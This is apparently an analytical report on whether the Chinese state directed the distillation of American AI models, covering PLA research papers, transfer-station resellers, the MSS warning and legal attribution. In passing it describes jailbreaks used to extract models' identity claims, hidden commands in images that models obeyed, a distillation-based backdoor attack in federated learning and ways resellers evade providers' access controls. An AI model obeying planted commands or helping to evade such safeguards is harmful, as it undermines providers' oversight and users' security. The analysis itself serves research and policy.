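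Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* makes available hundreds of pages of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy. The documents list Unit 61716, the internet regulator and the Taiwan Affairs Office as clients, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy claims in the documents that it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, according to the New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign* reports that Brett Goldstein, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, says GoLaxy uses DeepSeek.

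As GoLaxy's client, Unit 61716 may well have directed some of its propaganda, but Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of GoLaxy. DeepSeek's connection to the unit is even less direct, since it made software that GoLaxy could have downloaded.

#### Police

Chinese police are testing DeepSeek to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in camera footage and to combine information from different cases. Cheung and Lau report that most of these projects are still pilots, and that officers mainly use the model to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Adoption extended well beyond the police, with ports and big-city governments taking up generative AI within two months of R1's release, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*.

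Police suppliers also use distillation, usually to make a model small enough for cheap hardware. Engineers at CETC, a state-owned electronics group, distilled large security models into smaller ones that run on the processors inside street cameras and pick out faces in crowds. Cheung found that most research of this kind appears to use Chinese models as teachers. Some of those teachers may have gained part of their ability from American models, but the engineers who shrink them for a camera need not have had any contact with an American company.

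### Military researchers who copied American models

Some state employees have themselves trained models on the outputs of American models. Reuters based its August 2026 report on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and found that researchers linked to the PLA and other military institutions widely use distillation. According to the text carried by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers and shared the collection with Reuters, which verified it and added about two dozen cases. Cheung's study for Jamestown came out a few days before the Reuters report, so the two publications rest largely on the same evidence.

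They describe three projects in which researchers with military or paramilitary links clearly trained a model on an American model's outputs.

| Researchers | American model | What they trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xidian University, with a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police | OpenAI's InstructGPT | A model that reasons step by step |
| PLA Unit 96941, Beijing | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Small models that summarise computer code |
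| North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | A text classifier for monitoring and moderating social media |

Unit 96941's project is the most striking because the researchers belonged to the PLA. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The new model could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters says the researchers used GPT-3.5 on "sensitive military source code", but if they followed their own rule, the code they sent to OpenAI was not classified. Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because that service's unit numbers begin with 96.

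In these three projects, the state did the copying itself. It is less certain that all three broke the providers' rules. Claude is closed to users in China, so the North University team probably got round a restriction. Cheung points out that OpenAI's current policies also prohibit national security uses that it has not approved. That rule fits Unit 96941's project better than the ban on building competing models does, since a tool that summarises code inside a military network hardly competes with ChatGPT.

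These projects were much smaller than the campaigns that Anthropic reported. The Xidian team collected eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand, which nobody could do for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The American models were old or cheap. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in a family that Anthropic released in March 2024.

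Cheung argues that the papers show only the minimum of what China can do, because military journals take a year or two to publish and institutions have reason to conceal their best work. Both points are reasonable. The PLA could now be distilling newer models on a larger scale without publishing anything about it. But the papers aren't evidence that it is, and neither review describes a military project that used answers collected by DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other accused company. A paper that listed Alibaba as the source of a set of Claude transcripts would be much better evidence of a connection.

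Other papers in the collection concern distillation but not American models. The National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to run on drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition at sea. SiliconANGLE calls the drone model "U.S.-made", though the Reuters text does not. Reuters also reports that central and local governments subsidise research into smaller models for drones, satellites and other devices. These subsidies encourage the use of distillation to compress models, which is different from encouraging companies to open false accounts with Anthropic.

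### Checking Jamestown's sources

Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists are "systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models". The published study supports this claim less than its length suggests. Three of its footnotes lead to the wrong papers, judging by the papers' titles.

| What Cheung describes | Subject of the paper in the footnote |
| --- | --- |
| Hiding commands in pictures of tanks and warships, which GPT-4o and Claude then obeyed | Attacks on watermarks in neural networks |
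| Removing watermarks from a distilled model | Classifying text with limited hardware |
| Training a text classifier on Claude's output | Hidden commands in military systems that read images |

Each title fits one of the other descriptions, so Cheung probably found real papers and mixed up the notes. Reuters describes the same Claude project, so the account of it is unlikely to rest on a misreading. But the experiment with hidden commands tested whether American models could be hijacked and did not involve copying them.

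The claim that researchers are learning to hide distillation has a more serious problem. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to "avoid detection in distillation attacks", but its title is "A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning". In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals might do this to keep patients' records private, each sending in only changes to the model. A dishonest participant can send changes that plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that the attacker can trigger later. The paper is about using distillation to make such changes look normal, not about copying Claude or GPT-4 or hiding where a model came from.

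Cheung also describes a group from two PLA universities and an unnamed unit that distilled several models into a substitute and then practised attacking it. The study does not say whether any of the original models were American. A survey from the PLA's Army Engineering University proposes distilling knowledge of how to break models' safety rules into small automatic tools. These would help an attacker but would not reproduce the target model's abilities.

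The paper on removing watermarks is better evidence of an interest in concealment, and Cheung links its researchers to the PLA's Cyberspace Force. A watermark is a hidden pattern that can show where a model or its training data came from, so an army that wanted to copy models secretly would want to remove it. But security researchers who design watermarks also need to know how they fail. Without evidence that anyone used the method on a model distilled from an American one, the paper shows only that PLA researchers studied the problem.

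### Models that call themselves Claude

Cheung also cites *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a 2025 paper on a test of the Chinese companies' own models. Sunbowen Lee and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used jailbreaks to get past each model's trained answers about its identity, then asked who had made it and counted the contradictions. Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These two and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus were among the models with the most suspicious answers.

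The team also measured how closely models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. It concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as exceptions. The result for Doubao fits the report that ByteDance's founder banned the distillation of rival models, which is some reason to think that the test detects actual distillation.

A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that its developer distilled Claude. People have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations online since 2022, so a developer who trains on web text will pick up many in which an assistant gives its name. The developer could also have used a public dataset that someone else collected. In December 2023 users found that Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, sometimes said it was made by the Chinese company Baidu, but few people concluded that Google had distilled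 Baidu's model. Asking a model its name can also miss copying, because a developer can delete the copied model's name from the training data.

A provider's watermark would be stronger evidence. The provider can make its model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that only the provider knows how to test for, and the pattern can carry over into a model trained on the output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the US government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Cheung treats Lee's results as support for Bessent's claim, but cites only his statement, not the tests behind it.

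Neither kind of test can show who asked for the copying, but the source of Lee's paper offers some evidence about the state's role. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, published signs of distillation in leading Chinese models more than a year before Anthropic accused the companies. People on the state's payroll therefore had reason to suspect the practice early, though this doesn't show that a ministry knew about it. If Beijing had been running a secret programme to copy American models, it would have had good reason to block the paper, unless the officials in charge didn't see it in time.

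## How Chinese authorities treat access to American models

In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security (MSS) publicly warned people about transfer stations, the resellers that pass requests from China to American models. Police in Shanghai had already detained at least one operator by then. Chinese companies get many of Claude's answers through transfer stations, so an intelligence service that had ordered companies to copy Claude would normally want that access to continue. How strongly the warning and the detention count against state direction depends on what the authorities were trying to stop.

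### The MSS warning

The MSS (国家安全部) posted its warning on the messaging app WeChat on 8 June, and the state news agency Xinhua republished it in full as *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* ("AI transfer stations: guard against the risks") (2026).

The ministry first explains why people like transfer stations. One account gives access to many models, often below the official price, and users can pay with Chinese apps. They can also get around limits on "network access, official authorization, and cross-border transmission" to reach some foreign models (translation by the newsletter Sinocism). The ministry lists this among the conveniences and credits the stations with filling a gap in the market.

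It then lists four risks. Some stations keep what users send them and resell it to other AI developers, who use it for training. Some pass off cheap models as expensive ones. Some hide backdoors that let criminals steal passwords or take over a user's computer. Others send data to foreign servers without the security assessment that Chinese law requires, which could expose personal information, trade secrets or state secrets.

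The ministry advised users to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive material before sending anything, change their access keys regularly and turn off data sharing. It also said that anyone who suspected a station was being used to steal state secrets should call its hotline.

The first piece of advice, taken literally, would rule out Claude. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told the state-run magazine China Newsweek that Claude and GPT have no lawful resellers in mainland China, however a station presents itself. The MSS did not draw that conclusion or tell anyone to stop using American models. Its advice to remove sensitive data first suggests that it expected people to keep using the stations, though not necessarily for American models, since many stations also sell access to Chinese ones.

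The first risk the ministry listed comes close to describing one form of distillation, although the ministry did not use that term or mention false accounts or American companies' complaints. A stored conversation with Claude includes Claude's answers, and a developer who buys the conversation can train a model on them. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying such transcripts. Shao described the same trade to China Newsweek and said that sellers package conversations about programming, including the model's reasoning, for AI developers.

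By 8 June, then, China's main intelligence agency, the MSS, knew that AI developers were buying transfer stations' data for training. This is more specific than the Commerce Ministry's general defence of distillation, and it came three months before US agencies described government awareness as "likely". It does not show that the MSS knew what any of the six accused companies was doing. The MSS named no buyers, and it may have been concerned more with users' prompts than with the models' answers.

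### Rules older than the dispute

Chinese regulators were restricting access to American models long before anyone accused Moonshot or Alibaba of copying them. In February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to the public, at a time when officials were alarmed by its uncensored answers. Generative AI rules that took effect that August also require the internet regulator to have foreign services blocked if they don't comply with Chinese law.

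The regulator then publicly named and punished several website operators in 2024 for reselling access to ChatGPT without the required screening and registration, according to Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*. One of the orders against them came from Chongqing.

Ordinary regulatory motives could therefore explain the 2026 measures. A government that censors chatbots and controls data exports would probably act against a fast-growing market in unregistered foreign chatbots whether or not it knew about distillation. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the MSS warning as a sign that scrutiny of AI developers was spreading to the intermediaries that connect them with users. The MSS itself mentioned the internet regulator's existing campaign against abuses in AI services generally.

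### Police and closures

The best-documented police case concerns a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi ("melon rind"). In May 2026 he announced he was closing his station. According to China Newsweek, he wrote that police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to AI models, and that he was now on bail and expected a conviction. He had handed over his proceeds and could not refund his customers. Thirty-seven days is normally the longest Chinese police can hold a suspect before prosecutors must approve an arrest.

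If the operator posted the statement in May after 37 days in custody, police must have detained him by 24 April, more than six weeks before the MSS warning, so his case wasn't a response to it. The account is his own, and China Newsweek does not quote the police or say whose models he obtained. The injured company could have been Anthropic or a Chinese developer whose free trials he had abused. If it was Chinese, the case shows little about how the authorities regard access to Claude.

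Shao's explanation of the law suggests that it could apply in either case. A foreign provider's checks on passwords, devices and network addresses are technical protections, and Chinese courts may treat breaking them as intrusion into a computer system. Shao estimates that an operator with 10,000 users and monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) could face three to seven years in prison.

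The same reasoning might apply to an AI company that bypasses the same protections. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot relayed customers' requests through fraudulent accounts, Chinese prosecutors might have grounds to investigate Moonshot without a new law on distillation. There has been no public sign of such an investigation.

More closures followed over the summer. In mid-August *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a column on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reported that police and internet regulators had shut down a number of stations and taken criminal measures against their operators. One operator closed his shop and all his social media accounts after police took a competitor away for questioning. People in the trade estimated that 60 to 70 per cent of the stations visible online had disappeared in the three months since May.

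That estimate is rough, and it exaggerates what the police achieved, because transfer stations close all the time. According to the same column, a security team went back to a group of stations after six months and found over 70 per cent of the addresses dead. If stations close at a steady rate, about 45 per cent would have closed after three months without any unusual police action. American providers also caused some of the summer's closures by blocking the accounts that stations depend on. Many operators reopen under a new name.

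Reports from the autumn describe a market that was still busy. On 23 September, Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) gave the number of relay servers as 80,000 in its headline but over 10,800 in its summary. A Korean column by 안, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (2026), relays a report by The Information from an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where six of about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other American models. In November, Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) described a shadow market, partly paid for in cryptocurrency, that was still helping Chinese AI companies. China has banned cryptocurrency transactions since 2021, so the authorities would have a second reason to act against these sellers.

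None of these reports compares the market before and after the closures, so it may have shrunk. But sellers rent offices in Haidian, a district of Beijing, so they evidently don't expect the police to shut them down soon. The authorities could act more easily against sales on Xianyu, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba, which has long experience of removing listings that officials dislike. The August column found access to foreign models on sale there under thinly disguised names such as "smart conversation quota".

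### Claude Code, restricted from both sides

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic quietly added code to it that tried to identify Chinese users, and the discovery dominated Chinese technology news, according to ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?*. Anthropic said the code was meant to guard against distillation. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* cites a report by The Information that Alibaba then banned its employees from using the tool and told them to delete all Claude models.

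The ban was Alibaba's own decision, and the company had a good commercial reason for it. A foreign competitor's program that runs on engineers' computers and reports who they are is a risk to any company. The ban also doesn't show that Alibaba stopped distilling Claude. Anthropic's largest count for the company runs to the end of July, and a team that collects Claude's answers through false accounts doesn't need colleagues to have Claude Code on their laptops.

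Chang (2026) reports in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that two other large companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, had used overseas entities and cloud services to keep their access. According to The Decoder, some of these entities were in Singapore, and the companies also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. ByteDance's use of Claude is compatible with its founder's reported ban on distillation, since engineers can use Claude to write software without training a model on its answers.

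### A law against stealing Chinese AI

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence. The officials were discussing the theft of Chinese technology (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*), so the report does not show a move against the distillation of American models.

The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) describes the main proposal as restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. The officials also considered limiting who may invest in Chinese AI companies. According to Quartz (2026), Reuters relied on three people with knowledge of the talks, who gave no timetable and were not certain that any measure would follow.

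The talks fit a series of attempts to keep Chinese AI in China, including the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad.

A law on AI theft could still affect the dispute over distillation, depending on how its drafters define theft. If the definition covers only stolen weights and leaked secrets, Chinese companies could keep distilling American models without breaking Chinese law. If it also covers collecting a model's answers in bulk through false accounts, Beijing would be outlawing at home what American companies accuse Moonshot and Alibaba of doing to them. The Commerce Ministry, which would help draft the law, would then have to reconcile that definition with its own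 view that distillation is a neutral technique.

### Would the MSS close its own supply route?

The MSS's public warning would be strange if the ministry had directed the copying. It drew attention to the channel Chinese companies were using and encouraged customers to leave, even though their ordinary requests helped hide a distillation campaign. Several explanations for the warning are still consistent with state direction.

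One possibility is that Chinese agencies pursue different aims. The industry ministry, for example, could encourage distillation while the MSS worried about leaks. This is plausible, but it conflicts with the claim that the MSS's leadership runs the programme. It fits better with the claim that a provincial security bureau has a private arrangement, which the officials who wrote the WeChat post might not know about.

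Another possible explanation is that the authorities meant to discourage the public and leave favoured companies alone. The MSS did not ban anything, and the known police cases concern small operators. Large developers have subsidiaries abroad and their own accounts, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller. The copying evidently continued after the warning, since Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek come from July. But large companies would also have escaped prosecution if no official had thought about distillation, because a teenager running a website with stolen accounts is easier to prosecute than Alibaba. The pattern fits deliberate protection and neglect about equally well.

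Officials may also have wanted fewer stations so that they could supervise the rest. One operator told China Newsweek that suppliers had begun to demand an internet business licence from resellers. The licence requires a registered company with at least 1 million yuan in capital, and such companies are easier to monitor and instruct than hobbyists with rented servers. However, nobody appears to hold a licence to resell Claude in mainland China. If the government had wanted controlled access to American models, the obvious way to get it would have been to quietly permit one reliable company to resell them.

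The simplest explanation is that the MSS was worried about Chinese data leaving the country and cared little about American models' answers coming in. Three of the four risks in its warning concern the user's data or computer, and the fourth concerns customers who get a worse model than they paid for. The travel restrictions and the discussions about theft show the same concern. If so, the warning is only weak evidence against state direction, since an official could want Claude's answers and still object to careless resellers who send state secrets to the United States.

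If Anthropic's account is accurate, Moonshot and DeepSeek both relayed customers' data abroad without telling those customers. That would be the last of the MSS's four risks, on a larger scale and with more sensitive material than most transfer stations handle. Anthropic published the details in September, but by early December no Chinese agency had announced a penalty or an investigation.

Officials might be protecting the two companies because they value the copying, or equally because the companies are national champions. They might also be investigating in secret, or be unwilling to confirm an American company's accusation by acting on it. Each of these explanations would involve some tolerance, at least for a time, but none requires that anyone ordered the companies to use Claude.

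### Records that would settle more

Chinese police files and regulators' decisions would be more informative than the public warning, as would American companies' month-by-month counts of requests.

| Finding | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| An instruction to police to leave an accused company's accounts or resellers alone | Officials protected the copying, which is at least encouragement |
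| A permit for a Chinese company to resell Claude despite Anthropic's ban | Officials wanted access under their own control |
| A penalty on Moonshot or DeepSeek for sending customers' data to Claude | Officials put data security ahead of any benefit from the relaying |
| Requests from the six companies fell along with those from other users of transfer stations | The police action reached the copying, and nobody exempted the companies |
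| Requests from the six companies held steady while those from other users fell | The companies had official protection, or routes of their own |

American companies could supply the last two findings without China's help, but the results would need careful interpretation. Anthropic was also tightening its own controls in early July, so either those controls or the Shanghai police's action could explain a fall in requests in August. Requests might also recover within weeks, since ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* found that each new barrier, from phone checks to live face scans, had led to a new business in getting around it. To separate the effect of the police action from that of its own controls, Anthropic could compare Chinese users with those in other countries where it blocks access but the police took no action. Its published counts of the Chinese companies' requests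 overlap in time with the closures, but most are totals for a whole period, so they don't show whether requests fell as stations disappeared.

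## Whether commercial motives explain the copying

Competition and a shortage of chips may be enough to explain why Chinese AI companies copy American models, especially since a strong model's answers are cheap.

Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects how copying makes up for a shortage of chips. A developer that needs training examples can have its own model write them, which ties up its chips, or buy them from a model running on someone else's chips. Lambert thinks Chinese labs have more money than they can spend on computing power, so buying answers is one of their few ways to get more of it. Buying answers is also much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

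Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of text in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, his own team used 20 billion tokens of examples to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model. The research group Epoch AI puts the equivalent figure for DeepSeek's R1 at 6.4 billion, according to CNAS. Anthropic has not published the length of the exchanges. If they were shorter than Lambert assumed, the total would be proportionally lower.

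An AI company that raises hundreds of millions of dollars could pay for this much text without help from a ministry. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a price of $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 through a reputable transfer station. At that price, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $1.1 million to $3 million. The prompts would add to the cost, and prices were probably different when the companies collected the answers.

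US agencies also describe the copying as a way to save money and time. SecureWorld reports that they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

CNAS argues that companies in one of China's "most cutthroat markets" would be unlikely to keep distilling American models if it didn't help their business. It also says China has few suppliers of expert-written training data, so developers may rely on American models as a substitute. Interconnect, a different newsletter from Lambert's, expects Chinese suppliers to meet that need if demand grows. It thinks independent labs rely on distillation more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Anthropic's largest count is for Alibaba, a big technology company, which doesn't fit that view well.

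The companies doing the copying would probably do it on a large scale even without a state order, so the scale is not evidence of state direction. But a commercial motive doesn't rule out an order, since a company that already wanted to copy Claude would readily agree to do so for a ministry. Companies under commercial pressure can also choose not to copy, as ByteDance's reported ban on distilling rival models suggests.

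### A market in cheap access

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found that transfer stations usually charge 1 yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for $1. That is about 15 per cent of the official price at current exchange rates, and some charge 10 or 5 per cent.

Operators get access for less than Anthropic charges in several ways. They register accounts in bulk to collect $5 of free credit on each, resell other people's unused quotas, and split a $200 subscription among several users. Some buy accounts that criminals opened with stolen credit cards. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, adds that some resellers send requests through other companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots.

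Some operators also cheat their customers. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested 17 of these services. Models sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with almost 84 per cent for Google's own service. A company that bought its training data this way might be copying a much weaker model than the one it paid for, possibly a Chinese one.

Several Chinese developers have said that operators offer cheap access only to attract customers, and make their real profit by selling the customers' stored conversations. Qian could not verify that operators sell these conversations systematically, but she found several collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A developer could therefore train on answers that ordinary programmers obtained at work, without anyone having planned a distillation campaign.

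In September, the security firm Team Cymru published a count of the servers behind this trade. It confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and the number later passed 80,000. One operator can run many servers, so there are probably far fewer businesses than servers.

Team Cymru also looked at 17 relays that sent requests directly to Anthropic. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded only 1.4. The firm thought this could be a sign of large-scale automated querying. But programming tools often send long files and the earlier conversation with every request, so ordinary programmers would produce a similar imbalance. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that some groups of servers looked as if they were carrying out distillation. According to Markovic, the researchers could not confirm this because they could not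 read the prompts or answers.

### Similar conduct without a state task

Many organisations that nobody has accused of working for the state appear to use the same routes. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the reseller CloseAI advertises distillation as a use for its service and lists Baidu, Tencent, Tsinghua University and Peking University as customers on its website, though it may have exaggerated the list. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have named Baidu or Tencent as distillers. Ant Group and ByteDance also reportedly used overseas entities to reach Claude, and nobody has suggested that a ministry told them to.

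Developers outside China have also trained models on the outputs of American companies' models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, which used answers from OpenAI's GPT models. Lambert recalls that academics once worried about breaking the providers' terms this way, but no provider took action against the smaller developers. But these projects were much smaller than the Chinese campaigns and are not known to have involved thousands of false accounts.

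Fudan University also says that Cursor, an American programming tool, distilled a Chinese model by building Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The comparison is poor because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, so Cursor did not need to bypass any access controls. The main complaint was that Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi.

A dispute over LinkedIn is closer to the Chinese campaigns. Cimpanu reports that a California court ordered two software companies to stop harvesting data from the site in bulk. LinkedIn had accused them of using millions of accounts to do it. The case did not involve AI models, but it shows that companies may put great effort into collecting a competitor's or supplier's data for purely commercial reasons.

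### Do similar methods show coordination?

The main argument for coordination is CNAS's observation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used similar methods although they were after different capabilities.

Anthropic, the source of the comparison, says all three companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to reach Claude without detection. Almost any company in a country where Claude is unavailable would need similar methods to reach it. Anthropic also says all three targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and use of tools, so their aims overlapped more than CNAS implies.

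Shared software could explain further similarities. Of the first 10,867 relays that Team Cymru confirmed, 9,456 ran a free program called sub2api, and most of the rest ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. Two of these relays picked at random would run the same program more than three-quarters of the time. In CISPA's smaller sample, 11 of 17 services used one of two other free programs, according to the security company SOCRadar.

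SOCRadar also reports that Mandiant, Google's security business, named Claude Relay Service as a tool used by UNC5673, a hacking group with links to China. More than a thousand relays use the same software, and the people running them probably have nothing to do with the group, so shared software is weak evidence of coordination.

Engineers who change jobs could also carry methods from one company to another. This is plausible in a small industry, but no public account of the campaigns traces a method to a particular hire.

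Payment records would be better evidence of coordination. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods with one another, but it did not report that they shared any with Moonshot's or MiniMax's accounts. If one card had been used to pay for all three campaigns, investigators could try to identify its owner, though the owner might be a reseller that served all three companies.

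The overlap in the companies' targets is some evidence against central planning. According to SecureWorld's summary of the US advisory, all six companies took answers from Claude, and all but MiniMax also used GPT models. Several wanted the same skills, especially programming and using other software to carry out tasks. A ministry trying to get the most from a limited supply of accounts would probably have divided the work. But officials might also give several companies the same task to see which did best, so the overlap doesn't rule out state direction.

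Companies can also benefit from one another's copying without a state planner. As CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has used Claude's answers to improve its model, others can distil that model instead of Claude.

### Traffic over state-owned networks

The House committee found that the resellers it examined send traffic over China Telecom and China Unicom networks. It calls these networks the "critical backbone" of unauthorised access and says that bodies that answer to the Chinese state can access everything passing through them.

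The committee's sources for this finding are web pages of the resellers and hosting companies, including the hosting companies' descriptions of the connections to China they sell. A reseller with customers in China needs a good connection to them, and the state-owned carriers supply most of those connections. The carriers' involvement is therefore almost no evidence of who asked for the copying.

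The committee also probably overstates what the carriers can read. Software normally encrypts requests to AI services, so a carrier can see which computers are communicating and how much data they send, but it can't read the prompts. The reseller can read them, and Chinese police could demand them from a reseller in China.

Carriers' records could still help show that officials knew about the copying. If DeepSeek's offices exchanged large amounts of data with known relay servers, China Telecom's staff could notice and report it, but the committee does not say that anyone did.

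### Rewards for catching up

The Chinese government can encourage companies to match American models without telling them how. According to the House committee, the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) reaffirms the goal of controlling China's own AI technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus programme to spread AI through the economy. It aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

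These targets give companies a reason to produce good, cheap models quickly. An industry ministry plan from January 2026 also calls for small models for particular industrial uses, which developers can make by distilling their own large models. The House committee cites both the Five-Year Plan and the ministry's plan in a report that accuses China of stealing American AI. The committee does not identify a passage in either plan that tells companies to copy American models, although such a passage would have supported its accusation.

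CyberScoop writes that the scale of the copying shows that distillation is a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy". But the passage it quotes from the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory is about Chinese companies' AI development strategy. Distillation could be central to how these companies compete without being government policy.

Companies that catch up can expect more customers, easier access to state investment and perhaps a meeting with Xi Jinping. There is no public case of the authorities penalising a company for distilling an American model. These conditions make copying attractive even if officials never mention it. On the ladder of state involvement, this counts as encouraging companies to catch up and, if officials know about the copying, tolerating it.

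### The debate in China

Wang Xiang of Fudan University has said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS takes this as a reference to distilling American models. It also cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread.

The article from Fudan University defends distillation as normal practice and argues that it can't explain China's progress. DeepSeek, for example, developed more efficient ways for a model to handle long texts, and its engineers could not have learned how to do that from a competitor's answers. But the article warns that American restrictions could raise the cost of the later stages of training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data, which implies that Chinese developers depend on American models to some extent. In the longer term, the article predicts that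 the restrictions will push them to innovate more themselves.

The critics and defenders both describe distillation as something companies do for their own benefit. This is only weak evidence against state direction, because academics probably would not know about a secret arrangement between a company and a security agency, and could not safely write about it if they did.

### What each explanation predicts

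If officials directed the copying, the companies' behaviour might show it, for example in who paid for the accounts or which skills the companies collected. It is harder to tell whether officials tolerated the copying or didn't know about it, because the companies would behave much the same either way. The table's predictions for directed copying apply best to a programme involving several companies, and a quiet request to one company could leave none of these signs.

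| | Independent copying, unknown to officials | Tolerated copying | Directed copying | Observed so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Division of targets | Companies overlap because they want the same skills | Same | Companies divide the work, unless officials want them to compete | Heavy overlap; all six accused companies used Claude |
| Sharing of data | Only through sales or published models | Same | Companies pass answers to one another or to a state body | Some shared accounts and sales by data vendors; no known transfers on official orders |
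| Payment | Companies pay and look for bargains | Same | A state body may pay, or reward delivery | Shared bulk subscriptions and price comparisons; no known state payment |
| Skills copied | Those that help sell products | Same | Some that matter to the state but have little commercial use | Mostly programming, reasoning and tool use; the censorship and hacking skills also have commercial uses |
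| Official response | Possible penalties once officials find out | No penalties despite knowledge | Protection for the companies involved | No known penalties and no proof of protection |

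## When a company's act counts as the state's

If investigators found messages between a Chinese security bureau and an AI company, lawyers would still have to decide whether China was responsible for the company's copying. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which also binds states. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations.

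### Officials, delegated powers and ownership

Whatever a ministry, an army unit or a provincial bureau does in its official capacity counts as the state's act, even if the officials are junior or disobey orders. In one old case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French citizen, took him to their barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because they had used their position as officers. So when PLA Unit 96941 trained models on GPT-3.5's answers, that was China's act. An order from a provincial security bureau to a company would also be China's act, even without Beijing's approval.

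Under Article 5, a company's act also counts as the state's if the company is using governmental authority that the law gives it. If a railway company has police powers, its arrests count as the state's acts but its ticket sales do not. Collecting training data is ordinary business, like selling tickets. Chinese law also imposes a duty to help the intelligence services, but this doesn't change the result, because the duty applies to everyone and Article 5 requires a law that gives public powers to particular bodies.

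State ownership alone doesn't make a company's act the state's either. The commission's commentary gives the example of a state-owned oil company that seized foreign property. The seizure did not count as the state's act because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. Shanghai's stake in StepFun would therefore matter only if the city had used it to make StepFun copy American models.

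### Two tests of control

Under Article 8, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must concern the particular conduct at issue. International judges have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires.

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, set a demanding test in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

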